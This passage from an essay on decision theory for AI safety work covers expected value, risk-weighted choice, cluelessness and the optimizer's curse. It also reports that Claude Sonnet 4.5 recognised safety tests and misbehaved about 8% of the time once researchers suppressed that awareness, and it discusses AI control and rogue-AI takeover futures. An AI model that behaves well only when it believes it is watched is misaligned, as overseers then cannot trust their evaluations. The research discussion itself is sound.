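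Buterin's test is to consider what would happen if everyone who felt justified acted the same way. It applies even when one person's restraint has no connection with anyone else's, so it covers more than correlated choices. Carlsmith's point about developers who would race regardless therefore doesn't count against the test for someone who accepts it as a moral rule. Someone who cares only about results could reject the rule, but would still have to consider the companies that do reason alike, each citing the others as its reason to hurry.

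Staff can also act together without leaving. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which points out that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. A signature does little by itself, but unlike a resignation, it doesn't weaken a safety team if too few others join in. But the statement doesn't commit anyone to using the tools. One supporter warned in a comment published with it that the approach works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. Benton believes the technical tools are achievable but sees a political obstacle and also a legal one, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could currently face antitrust liability.

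## Whether expected value should guide the choice

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks narrower safety problems on which it can measure progress using current models. The main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Without fully understanding the network, researchers altered its internal activity to suppress this awareness, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

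Richard Ngo argued in the comments that much of the field had stopped seeking a deep understanding of intelligence and settled for modest improvements. Only two kinds of work seemed "robustly good" to him: research into the mechanisms inside networks, and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent with goals. He couldn't tell whether evaluations, RLHF and almost all governance work were good, bad or likely to cancel out "even in expectation". Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, replied that the work Ngo doubted could certainly be net negative, as could almost any action, including a donation to a malaria charity. But he held that "in aggregate it is substantially positive expected risk reduction".

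### Facts or decision theory

Shah wasn't sure what kind of disagreement this was. If Ngo thinks the good and harm from such work average out to about zero, he can accept expected value as his guide and still see no reason to do the work, and he and Shah disagree about facts. But Ngo might instead think people should avoid actions that could backfire, even when those actions do good on average. In that case, Shah said, they disagree about decision theory.

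Much of the exchange was about facts. Ngo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%, which surprised Shah. If success follows a logistic curve and the world is somewhere near the middle of it, many ordinary improvements should help. Shah could think of two ways this might not hold. The world might already be almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, with little in between, or people might be unable to tell improvements from setbacks. Ngo's view seems closest to the second, since he thinks engineering without deep understanding depends on luck and can easily do harm. Shah is more hopeful about learning by trial and error. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, he said he expects people to see problems coming, and that researchers can already work step by step on challenges such as overseeing superhuman systems.

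Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, so its expected value is +0.20. Someone might reject it because they think the odds are even, in which case better evidence could change their mind. They might also accept the 60% and still reject the project because they don't choose by expected value. Ngo never said which was closer to his own position.

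"Robustly good" can't mean having no chance of harm. Shah thinks almost any reasonable part of the field would have at least a 10% chance of making things worse, including the scientific work that Ngo favours, though he considers that work less likely to do harm. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about deep truths also drove much of the progress in AI. Ngo answered that deep learning had advanced by putting the effort to understand cognition on hold. Even if Ngo is right about the history, anyone who wants robustly good work still has to decide how much risk of harm to accept for a given benefit.

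### The case for expected value

The best-known argument for an averaging rule comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s imagined someone choosing between lotteries, or options whose possible outcomes have given probabilities. They made four assumptions about the person's preferences. *Completeness* means that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. *Transitivity* means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. *Continuity* means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they find some lottery between A and C exactly as good as B. *Independence* means that if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% leads to the same thing either way, and likewise for any other percentage.

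Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if they had given each outcome a number, its *utility*, and always chose the lottery with the highest average utility. The proof is sound, so a critic of the conclusion has to reject one of the conditions.

Transitivity is the easiest axiom of expected utility theory to defend. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money. Completeness is more doubtful in AI safety, where a person may have no view about which of two jobs is better, particularly if their credences are imprecise. Continuity matters most when the chances are tiny and the stakes are vast.

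Independence has attracted the most criticism, beginning with examples by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) gives a simple version. Someone might prefer a small benefit for certain to a lottery with a 98% chance of the same small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same person might prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. In each pair, both options give the same result with 98% probability (the small benefit in the first pair, nothing in the second). For the remaining 2%, the choice in both pairs is between the small benefit and an even chance of the large benefit or nothing. Independence therefore requires the same preference in both pairs, but this person chooses the small benefit in the first and the chance of the large one in the second.

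Defenders of independence say that a result that doesn't depend on the choice gives no reason to choose either way. Critics answer that certainty is valuable in itself, and that only one of the four options guarantees a benefit. Both positions are coherent, so the axioms provide a good but not conclusive case for maximising average utility.

The four axioms also don't show that utility is proportional to *V*. Someone who thinks that saving a second million lives matters less than saving the first can satisfy all four while being cautious about gambles with lives. The axioms support maximising the expected value of *V* only if we add the premise that each unit of *V* matters as much as the last.

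That premise isn't needed if the only possible outcomes are survival and catastrophe. If survival has a utility of 1 and catastrophe a utility of 0, the average utility of any action is the probability of survival. Everyone who accepts the axioms and prefers survival must then choose the action that makes survival most likely.

A more familiar argument is that choosing by expected value gives better results in the long run, because good and bad luck cancel out. This argument is much weaker for a researcher who makes only a few career choices than for a health service that makes many decisions. Counting everyone else's decisions adds more choices, but the results of safety projects depend on some of the same causes, so much of the luck doesn't cancel out. A catastrophe would also end the series of choices before later successes could make up for it. The axioms don't depend on a long run, since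 they apply to a single choice.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the leading alternative for people who reject independence. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip has an expected value of 50, but Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to take the 49. She would do so because she cares more about avoiding a bad result than about getting an excellent one, not because her pleasure diminishes with each new bird.

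Buchak's formula starts with the worst outcome and adds the improvement that each better outcome brings. Expected value multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak multiplies it by a function *R* of that probability. *R* rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the probability does. A cautious person's *R* gives less weight than the probability itself, as with *R*(*p*) = *p*², which treats a gamble as if it had to succeed twice in a row. For work that either gains *G* or loses *L*:

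Risk-weighted value = −*L* + *R*(*p*) × (*G* + *L*)

The project with 60% odds of +1 and 40% odds of −1 has an expected value of +0.20. With *p*² as the weighting, its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.36 × 2 = −0.28, so a person this cautious would turn it down.

The work is worth doing if *R*(*p*) is above the break-even chance, *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *R*(*p*) = *p*², then *p* must be above the square root of the break-even chance. The required chance of net benefit rises from 50% to 71% if *G* and *L* are equal, and from 75% to 87% if the loss is three times the gain. Even a cautious person needs to know the sizes of the gain and loss as well as the chance of net benefit, because a project with a 45% chance of a gain five times its possible loss would still pass, since it needs only 41%.

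Sheila's risk concerns what happens to her. Applying Buchak's formula to AI safety requires choosing which outcome to evaluate. The calculation that gave −0.28 used the project's net effect, *V*. Using the state of the world after the project, which also depends on many other things, may reverse the answer.

### Risk to the world and risk in one's own effect

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and an action has a 55% chance of raising this by one percentage point and a 45% chance of lowering it by one. The chance of survival with the action is then 0.55 × 81% + 0.45 × 79% = 80.1%.

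| What the person evaluates | Without the action | With the action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, by expected value | 0.800 | 0.801 | Act |
| Survival, weighted by *p*² | 0.640 | 0.642 | Act |
| Own effect in points, by expected value | 0 | +0.1 | Act |
| Own effect in points, weighted by *p*² | 0 | −0.395 | Don't act |

Anyone who cares only about survival prefers the action, however risk-averse they are. Catastrophe is the worst outcome whether or not they act, and acting raises the chance of avoiding it from 80% to 80.1%. No choice of *R* can reverse this preference, because *R* always rises with the probability. Only someone who gives extra weight to the possibility that their own action makes things worse will object.

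Philosophers use the term *difference-making risk aversion* for wanting to be confident that your own work makes a difference. Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours that this is very different from the usual kind of risk aversion, which is about how the world turns out. People who want to be confident of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, because humanity will probably survive or die out regardless of what they do. But someone who is risk-averse in the usual sense may have more reason than most people to work on preventing a disaster.

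*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which it defines as wanting the world to be better. One of its examples depends on a fair coin toss. The numbers below show how good the world will be, with the example's small bonus to option B set at 1.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
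| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose a fair coin decides how much good results. Doing nothing gives 10 on heads and 0 on tails, A gives 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and B gives 10 on heads and 21 on tails. B *stochastically dominates* A, because it is at least as likely as A to reach any level of goodness and more likely to reach 21. But compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 either way, while B adds 0 on heads and 21 on tails. Someone who applies the *p*² weighting to their own effect values A at 10 and B at 5.25, so they choose A even though B offers the world better prospects.

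Disliking risk in one's own effect can also lead people to undermine a goal they share. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each fund a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but also does a little harm. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. If both donors dislike risk in their own effect, they both choose safe projects, which saves four lives and does the small harm twice. Two risky projects would have saved four lives without any harm. Two AI safety funders would be in the same position if one backed work that helps only if alignment is easy and the other backed work that helps only if it is hard, because one of the two grants would help in either case.

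Greaves and colleagues note that Rio and Renzo would avoid the problem if each cared about the risk in what they achieve together. But it's hard to say why the group should stop at two, and widening the group to include everyone leads back towards caring about the world as a whole.

Aversion to making things worse also requires a fixed idea of what counts as doing nothing, which is often unclear in AI safety. Suppose the 80.1% example describes work at a frontier company. A person deciding whether to join would see a 45% chance of making things worse and stay out. An employee who regards staying as the default would see a 55% chance of making things worse by leaving, and so would stay. They make opposite choices even though they agree on every fact and have the same attitude to risk. Expected value doesn't have this problem, because changing the baseline changes every option's expected score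 by the same amount.

*Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to repair the attitude. It suggests treating every option as a possible baseline and sorting each option's outcomes before comparing them. After sorting, it no longer matters which outcomes go with which state of the world. If sorting means comparing worst with worst and best with best, it gives the right answer in the coin example, where B's worst outcome equals A's 10 and its best exceeds A's 20. But it also removes the objection to the action that raises survival to 80.1%, because the world never ends up worse when the sorted outcomes are compared. A person who adopts this repair has mostly given up the kind of aversion to making things worse that first separated them from Shah.

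Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is always wrong to care about one's own effect. They suggest that people may want their lives to be meaningful, which is different from wanting the world to be better. A researcher could reasonably choose a safer career for that reason, but would be mistaken to present it as best for humanity. Anyone who has already lowered *p* to allow for bias in favour of their own work shouldn't also demand a margin of safety for that bias.

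### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Aversion to making things worse may also come from a moral rule. On many moral views, causing harm is worse than failing to prevent the same amount of harm. It would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy person to save two patients who need organs, even if the operation were certain to work. Risk aversion can't explain that judgment, because nothing is uncertain.

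One way to apply the rule to uncertain work is to weight the harm it causes *k* times as heavily as an equal benefit. The work is then acceptable only if *pG* is greater than *k* × *qL*. In the 80.1% example, the gain and loss are the same size, so the action is unacceptable for any *k* above about 1.22. People who think causing a catastrophe is even slightly worse than failing to prevent one could therefore reject much work that is good on average.

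Kowalczyk and Venkatesh discuss a possible duty to avoid significant risks of harm to people who haven't consented to them. They say such a duty would fit common intuitions about cases like a risky operation, which seems permissible if the patient has agreed to it, but they don't claim that the duty exists. Nobody has asked the public to consent to the risks of AI safety work. But the action in the 80.1% example raises each person's own chance of surviving the danger, without taking anything from one group to help another, so everyone has a self-interested reason to agree to it. That makes it more like the operation than like the surgeon's killing.

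It's also unclear what counts as a significant risk. A researcher whose job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction might call the chance negligible. But extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so that chance amounts to over 8,000 deaths on average. The rule gives different answers depending on whether "significant" refers to the chance or to the average number of deaths.

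How directly the work does harm also matters. A safety method that attracts investment leads to catastrophe only if other people choose to build dangerous systems. Many who accept the rule think a person is less responsible for harm that others freely choose to do. Training a frontier model contributes more directly, so the moral objection is stronger against a job like Drake Thomas's than against publishing safety research, even if both have the same chance of net benefit.

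### When survival may be worse than extinction

So far, we have treated survival as a single good outcome. But ordinary risk aversion about how the world turns out can change the answer if some futures in which we survive are terrible.

In his article, Pettigrew gives the extreme example of a donor who can leave things as they are, support a charity that makes extinction less likely, or support one that brings about a painless end to humanity. His model has four possible futures, and he measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

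| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The charity working to prevent extinction lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other futures become more likely in proportion. This adds about a billion happy years in expectation, while saving a hundred young children adds around 7,000 years of ordinary life.

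Pettigrew then applies Buchak's theory with *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, or a more cautious function. Someone using *p*^1.5 would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new birds the same as seeing about 35 for certain. The long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 but gets a weight of only about 1 in 32 million. The long miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10 million and gets a weight of 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, and it gets almost five times the weight, so the cautious donor ranks the charity that ends humanity first and the one that prevents extinction last.

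The result depends on the chance of a miserable future that is as bad as the happy one is good. Without that chance, making extinction less likely would shift probability from a worse outcome to better ones, and no amount of caution would be a reason to oppose it. Pettigrew doesn't endorse ending humanity. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the utilitarian view of value in the model, or with judging actions by their consequences, and he remains agnostic.

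He also argues that even people who don't mind risk should give weight to the attitudes of people who do. He imagines eight climbers on one rope. The leader has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section, and knows that three of them would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should descend, although the other five would go on. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes how a similar argument extends to future people. On this argument, we should be cautious on their behalf because nobody knows their attitudes, and this caution makes preventing extinction less desirable.

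Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that the leader may simply have a duty not to risk hurting people without their consent. They add that what we do now affects who will exist later and what attitudes to risk those people will have, so there is no settled set of attitudes to defer to. For example, a parent's choice between two lives might determine whether they have a cautious child or a bold one, and whichever child exists could prefer that the parent had chosen the other life.

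Their most practical reply is that ending humanity is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. If making good futures more likely would reduce that risk by the same amount, it would be the better choice whatever one's attitude to risk. People would also be unlikely to accept extinction voluntarily, and violent ways of causing it could make a miserable future more likely. For AI safety, this suggests that a risk-averse person should favour work that prevents tyranny or lasting suffering over work that only keeps humanity alive. Such a person might object to an alignment method that any would-be dictator could use, even if it made human survival more likely.

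### Uncertainty about everything else

Even people who disagree about risk should accept an option that stochastically dominates the alternatives, since it is at least as likely as any of them to reach any given level of value. This rule seems too weak to be much use. For example, a project with a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −1 doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid the −1.

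In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) shows that the rule can be much more demanding. If what matters is the total value of the world, that total depends mostly on things the person doesn't control and is very uncertain about. With enough of this background uncertainty, many gambles with higher expected value also become stochastically dominant.

As an invented example, suppose the value of everything except the project is distributed symmetrically around zero, and the probability of a deviation falls exponentially with its size, by about 63% for every 10 units. The table compares the chance that the total value reaches a given level with and without the project.

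| Total value of the world | Chance of reaching it without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| −30 or better | 97.51% | 97.55% |
| 0 or better | 50.00% | 50.95% |
| +30 or better | 2.49% | 2.55% |

The project improves the chance of reaching each of these levels and every other level. Someone who applies Buchak's *p*² weighting to the total value of the world must therefore accept the project, even though the same weighting gave −0.28 when applied to the project's effect alone. The bad outcome is still possible, but it's a small change to a total that was already very uncertain.

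Tarsney's argument depends on the shape of the background uncertainty as well as its size. If the value of everything else followed a bell curve, the project would slightly raise the chance of totals several standard deviations below the average, so it wouldn't dominate doing nothing, and an extremely cautious person could still refuse it. The argument also won't persuade someone who cares about their own effect for its own sake, because they don't count the value of the rest of the world.

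Under Tarsney's approach, people may also refuse gambles whose expected value depends on tiny chances of extreme payoffs. For example, a project that loses 1 unit of value but has a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining a trillion has an expected value of +999. In the invented example, it lowers the chance that the world reaches zero or better from 50% to about 45%, so it doesn't dominate doing nothing.

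### Tiny chances of vast value

Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the willingness to give up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Maximizing expected value requires such gambles whenever possible values have no upper limit, because a large enough prize can make up for any improbability. Many people think a theory that requires them must be wrong.

Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Replacing a certain good with a 99% chance of something ten times better looks like an improvement. The step can be repeated, each time multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the prize by ten. After 1,000 steps the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps shrinking with further steps. Anyone who accepts every step and transitivity must prefer the last gamble to the original certainty. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects that conclusion must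 hold that some step isn't an improvement, even though it lowers the chance of success by only 1% of its previous level.

Someone who gives utility an upper limit can stop trading slightly lower chances for prizes ten times larger, because near the limit the larger prize is barely better. Such a limit is consistent with all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but it means that the difference between a good future and a much better one eventually counts for almost nothing, and there is no agreed way to set the limit.

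Another proposal is to ignore chances below some threshold. Greaves and colleagues discuss a donor who could give $1,000 to prevent extinction but thinks the money has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of making the difference. They point out that this is the chance that *her donation* matters, and that extinction itself could still be likely. Ignoring such small chances leads to problems like those of difference-making risk aversion. Suppose that 10,000 people could each lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a million. Together they would lower it by one percentage point, but if each of them ignored chances below one in 100,000, none of them would act.

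The fanaticism objection is much weaker against most AI safety work than against a project that looks worthwhile only because someone multiplied a minute probability by the value of trillions of future lives. Christiano, for example, puts the risk of losing control of AI at 15%. If a person thinks the danger is that large and the field can reduce it noticeably, the argument for helping doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. The same caution about minute probabilities applies to harms, since a remote story about how a project might ruin the whole future can just as easily make its expected value negative.

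### Using a rule instead of a calculation

A person can accept expected value as the standard for good decisions and still doubt that people should try to calculate it. The commenter on the Google DeepMind post who had worried about curiosity argued that good strategy takes a lot of reasoning about consequences, because the world now changes too fast for virtues and rules of thumb to keep up. The commenter also conceded that people are very bad at this reasoning. Ngo replied that this is a reason to look for strategies that don't depend on that reasoning, such as doing good science and acting with integrity.

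Ngo's advice could be right even by the standard of expected value. Suppose that half of all possible projects do 1 unit of good and half do 1 unit of harm, and that a funder can tell which is which 55% of the time. The projects it approves will do 0.1 units of good on average. If research aimed at understanding does 0.2 units of good on average, the funder would do more good by funding only that research than by judging projects one by one. But if the funder could identify good projects 65% of the time, the projects it chose would do 0.3 units of good on average, and following Ngo's advice would do less good. Whether to follow the advice therefore depends on how well anyone can estimate the effects of AI safety work.

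## Whether the sizes can be estimated at all

The average gain and average loss from AI safety work are usually harder to estimate than its chance of net benefit. A plausible argument may be enough to show whether an effect is probably good or bad. To estimate the effect's size, a researcher who fears speeding up AI must guess how many weeks their method would save other developers, how much each lost week of preparation adds to the risk, and how much the method itself reduces the risk. Past results help little, since the average may depend on rare extreme outcomes.

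Suppose a researcher is sure that a project will have some effect and puts its chance of net benefit between 45% and 55%. They set the average loss at 1 and think the average gain is between 0.5 and 2. The table gives the expected value at the extremes.

| | *G* = 0.5 | *G* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 45% | −0.325 | +0.35 |
| *p* = 55% | −0.175 | +0.65 |

Moving *p* across its range changes the expected value by at most 0.30, while moving *G* across its range changes it by at least 0.675. Even if the researcher learned that *p* was exactly 50%, the expected value could be anything from −0.25 to +0.50. Learning *G* would show whether the expected value is positive or negative, unless *G* is between about 0.82 and 1.22.

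Taking the middle of the range doesn't solve the problem, because the sign of the expected value then depends on whether the loss or the gain is set to 1. Suppose *p* is 50% and the researcher knows only that the gain is between half the loss and twice the loss. If they set the loss to 1 and treat the gain *G* as equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the mean of *G* is 1.25 and the expected value is +0.125. If they instead set the gain to 1 and spread the loss evenly from 0.5 to 2, the expected value is −0.125.

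### Slightly above 50%, or no number at all

Luke Muehlhauser, who assessed AI grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that whenever he investigates an AI-related project he finds it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". The remark appears in a forum discussion begun by MichaelStJules (2021), *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* Muehlhauser said he therefore does mostly indirect work, such as creating knowledge and bringing in talent. This partly postpones the question, because the people he brings in will also have to choose projects.

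Someone who talks like this may have a definite credence close to one half, such as 51%. Or they may have no definite credence and be unable to say, even after weighing the arguments, whether benefit is more likely than harm, less likely, or equally likely. Philosophers represent this as an *imprecise credence*, a set of probabilities such as everything from 45% to 55%.

A small piece of new evidence can tip an exact probability towards one side without tipping a range. Anthony DiGiovanni, whose views were the topic of EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), gives the example of a person wondering whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. The person learns that an open letter in favour of a pause has grown from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If they started at exactly 50%, they should now lean slightly towards the pause. If they started with a range of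 45% to 55%, they might move to 46% to 56%, which still doesn't favour either side.

People easily switch between having a credence in net benefit barely above 50% and having no definite credence. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, a post by someone who had spent two years in the field, says that nobody knows how large or how likely the work's best and worst outcomes are. It recommends dividing resources among several causes, including AI safety. A commenter complained that the post kept switching between the two positions and asked which one the writer held. The commenter argued that without a definite credence, there is no more reason to give AI safety a share than to give one to its exact opposite. The writer admitted the inconsistency and chose "clueless or agnostic".

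The commenter was right about the switching, but even if the probability of net benefit were definitely 51%, the sign of the expected value would still depend on the sizes of the gain and the loss.

Some options can still be ranked when they have no definite expected value. Under the rule DiGiovanni uses, one option is better than another if its expected value is higher for every combination of numbers the person considers admissible. The project in the table is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. A revised version with an average loss of 0.9 instead of 1 would be better than the original for every combination, so the researcher should prefer it. But a different project that was certain to do 0.05 units of good would be better than doing nothing, but not better than the project in the table. A funder who follows this rule therefore can't assume that a reliably positive grant is preferable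 to a doubtful one.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni argues from three premises that people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, have no definite expected value for any action.

One standard requires anyone who prefers an action because of its total consequences to have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all those consequences, would give it the higher expected value. They don't need to produce the numbers, but a rule of thumb such as "prevent obvious disasters" is not enough unless they have reason to think that following it improves the total.

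Another difficulty is that a person may understand the possible outcomes only in outline. Any precise value they assign is then arbitrary, and so is insisting that one action must be better. The researcher who could get +0.125 or −0.125 from the same information had this problem on a small scale.

The remaining premise is that everyone's understanding of total consequences is this vague. DiGiovanni calls the problem *unawareness*. There are possible outcomes nobody has thought of, and people think of others only in broad categories such as "misaligned AI takes over", which covers very different worlds. He adds that altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of a project, and should expect to find more.

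He concludes that total consequences give nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other. Honesty and compassion can still guide people, because the reasons they provide don't depend on adding up consequences over the whole future. The conclusion doesn't help critics who want safety work to stop, because total consequences give no reason to prefer stopping either.

DiGiovanni applies the argument to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. He makes what he calls wild guesses about how the work changes the chances of several lasting futures and how much each is worth. In one case, the work lowers the chance of permanent rule by rogue AI by two percentage points, one of which goes to benevolent human rule. He values the rogue AI's future at 0.7. If benevolent human rule is worth 2, the work adds 0.0058 to the expected value of the future.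 If it is worth 0.2, the work subtracts 0.0122. The research works as intended either way, so a better estimate of whether it works would not show whether its expected value is positive or negative. But many readers will doubt that a future under rogue AI could be worth more than one under benevolent humans, and the more they doubt it, the less this example should persuade them.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are much more confident about the numbers in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They ask what someone would have to believe for $100 spent on AI safety to save only 0.001 lives on average, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. The person might expect 10^14 future people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 0.001% of that chance. Multiplying these gives 10,000 lives per $1 billion, or 0.001 per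 $100. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable. They also think that no reasonable set of probability functions would include even one that rates work on AI risk so low.

They may be right that nobody should believe all three figures. But multiplying three positive numbers can't give a negative one, so the calculation assumes that the spending lowers the risk. To support this assumption, Greaves and MacAskill say it would be overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than doing the opposite of what was intended. That claim is about *p* and *q*, not the sizes. Suppose, with invented figures, that $1 billion has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 1% of its current level and a 45% chance of raising it by 1.2%. On average it cuts the risk by 0.01%, ten times the reduction in their example. If the possible increase is 1.3%, the same spending raises the risk by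 0.035% on average.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss unawareness by comparing present-day altruists to people in the Middle Ages who might have tried to help the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, without any idea that science would matter more. They answer that a model can include a state for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and that a decision can be rational given what one knows even if further thought would change it. DiGiovanni replies that a person can't weigh this state against the others without giving it a value, and has no basis for choosing one.

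### Acting on a best guess

Michael Dickens, who replied to DiGiovanni in August 2026, thinks people should act on their best guess, as if they could state a precise probability after enough thought. He points out that nobody knows every way a sandwich might kill them, yet people eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni had answered that people understand how sandwiches work and have eaten many safely. Dickens objects that unknown dangers are by definition outside that understanding, and that relying on past success always means extrapolating to a new case.

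Dickens also argues that forecasting gets harder by degrees, from dice to world politics to the far future. Political forecasters never have a complete list of possibilities, but their probabilities contain information, so he sees no justification for a line beyond which guesses are worthless. DiGiovanni wrote in September that he had only ever claimed a difference of degree. He thinks estimates of total consequences are so imprecise that arbitrary choices decide the answer, which isn't true of estimates about sandwiches.

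Other participants, including Jim Buhler in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), found it unclear where this line falls. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes the related objection that finding a question difficult is different from claiming that nobody could form a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they investigated.

Predictability can be a matter of degree and still fall close to zero. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts declined towards chance at five years. This finding is compatible with useful forecasts about AI safety work, such as whether companies will adopt a method within two years, but it gives much less support to estimates of how good the world will be centuries later.

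Dickens's most important assumption is that effects nobody has thought of balance out in expectation. He imagines two hidden piles of heavy objects, with weak reasons to think each might be the heavier one. He would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same, but on average he expects no difference between them.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to estimate their sum as zero. If someone discovers a new way for safety work to backfire, that should also change their view of the effects they haven't discovered, so the estimate would no longer be zero. Dickens could accept this and adjust his estimate, but he would then have to say by how much.

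A commenter on Dickens's post proposed a test in which you weigh the conflicting reasons and then learn that a light wind has blown a little dust from one pile onto the other. If you bet that the pile that gained dust is heavier, you must have assumed that the earlier reasons cancelled exactly. Dickens's thought experiment doesn't show that they do, and it appeals to people who already find balance a natural starting point.

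Assuming symmetry also gives different results depending on how much is treated as unknown. *Axiological Cluelessness* considers someone who is completely ignorant about the value of the long-term future. If good and bad futures are equally likely, that value averages zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives that the extinction itself would take. The paper finds that some global health charities would then be more cost-effective than reducing existential risk. Dickens assumes symmetry only for considerations nobody has thought of, so the known ones decide the result.

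In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, Ben_West (2026) tries to replace the assumption with an estimate. He treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time, where people have the relevant facts but haven't worked out all their implications. On this model, people can limit and estimate the problem, and so judge how much longer to deliberate. The model seems to fit an overlooked side effect on competing developers well. It fits less well where nobody has the relevant facts yet, as with the motives of future AI systems.

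Someone choosing a job may have no practical alternative to assuming that the good and bad effects they can't foresee balance out. They should then say that the job looks good on the effects they can foresee, which is a weaker claim than saying it is good in expectation.

### The best-looking option

Even people who are willing to make estimates should expect the highest one to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Each estimate may be as likely to be too high as too low, but choosing the highest tends to select a project that was overestimated.

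Suppose a funder compares ten projects whose true expected values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the funder's estimates have independent errors of the same typical size. The highest of the ten estimates will average about +2.2, but that project's true expected value will average only about +1.1. An estimate of +2.2 has a 94% chance of being too high.

The remedy is *shrinkage*, which means moving each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, with less reliable estimates moved further. If the true values have standard deviation *s* and the errors have standard deviation *e*, the funder should keep a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the distance between the estimate and the average. In the table, *s* is 1.

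| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected, if the average project is worth 0 | Corrected, if the average project is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest and well understood | +3 | 1 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambitious and speculative | +6 | 3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The speculative project looks twice as good as the alternative before shrinkage, but less than half as good afterwards. If all the estimates were equally unreliable, shrinkage would not change their order, and the funder should still pick the highest.

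Shrinking a project's estimate towards a negative average can change its sign, as the last column shows, whereas shrinking it towards zero never does. So a funder needs to know whether typical AI safety projects do good, which people disagree about. Someone who is very uncertain, shrinks an estimate most of the way to zero, and goes ahead with the project because the estimate is still positive has assumed that the average project does no net harm.

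### When the sign depends on what counts

The value of *V* also depends on what people want from the future. *Suffering risks*, or s-risks, are possible events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if AI systems created vast numbers of minds that could suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks*, argue that superintelligent AI could cause or prevent such suffering, and that some kinds of safety work would help prevent it.

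MichaelStJules asked why anyone expects safety work to lower this risk more than it raises it. An AI that wiped out humanity while pursuing a goal unrelated to minds might cause little suffering afterwards. Safety work makes that outcome less likely, but some of the futures that replace it could contain far more suffering. The most worrying futures are *near misses*, in which developers get an AI's goals almost right. Such an AI might fill the universe with minds that were meant to be happy but are mentally ill.

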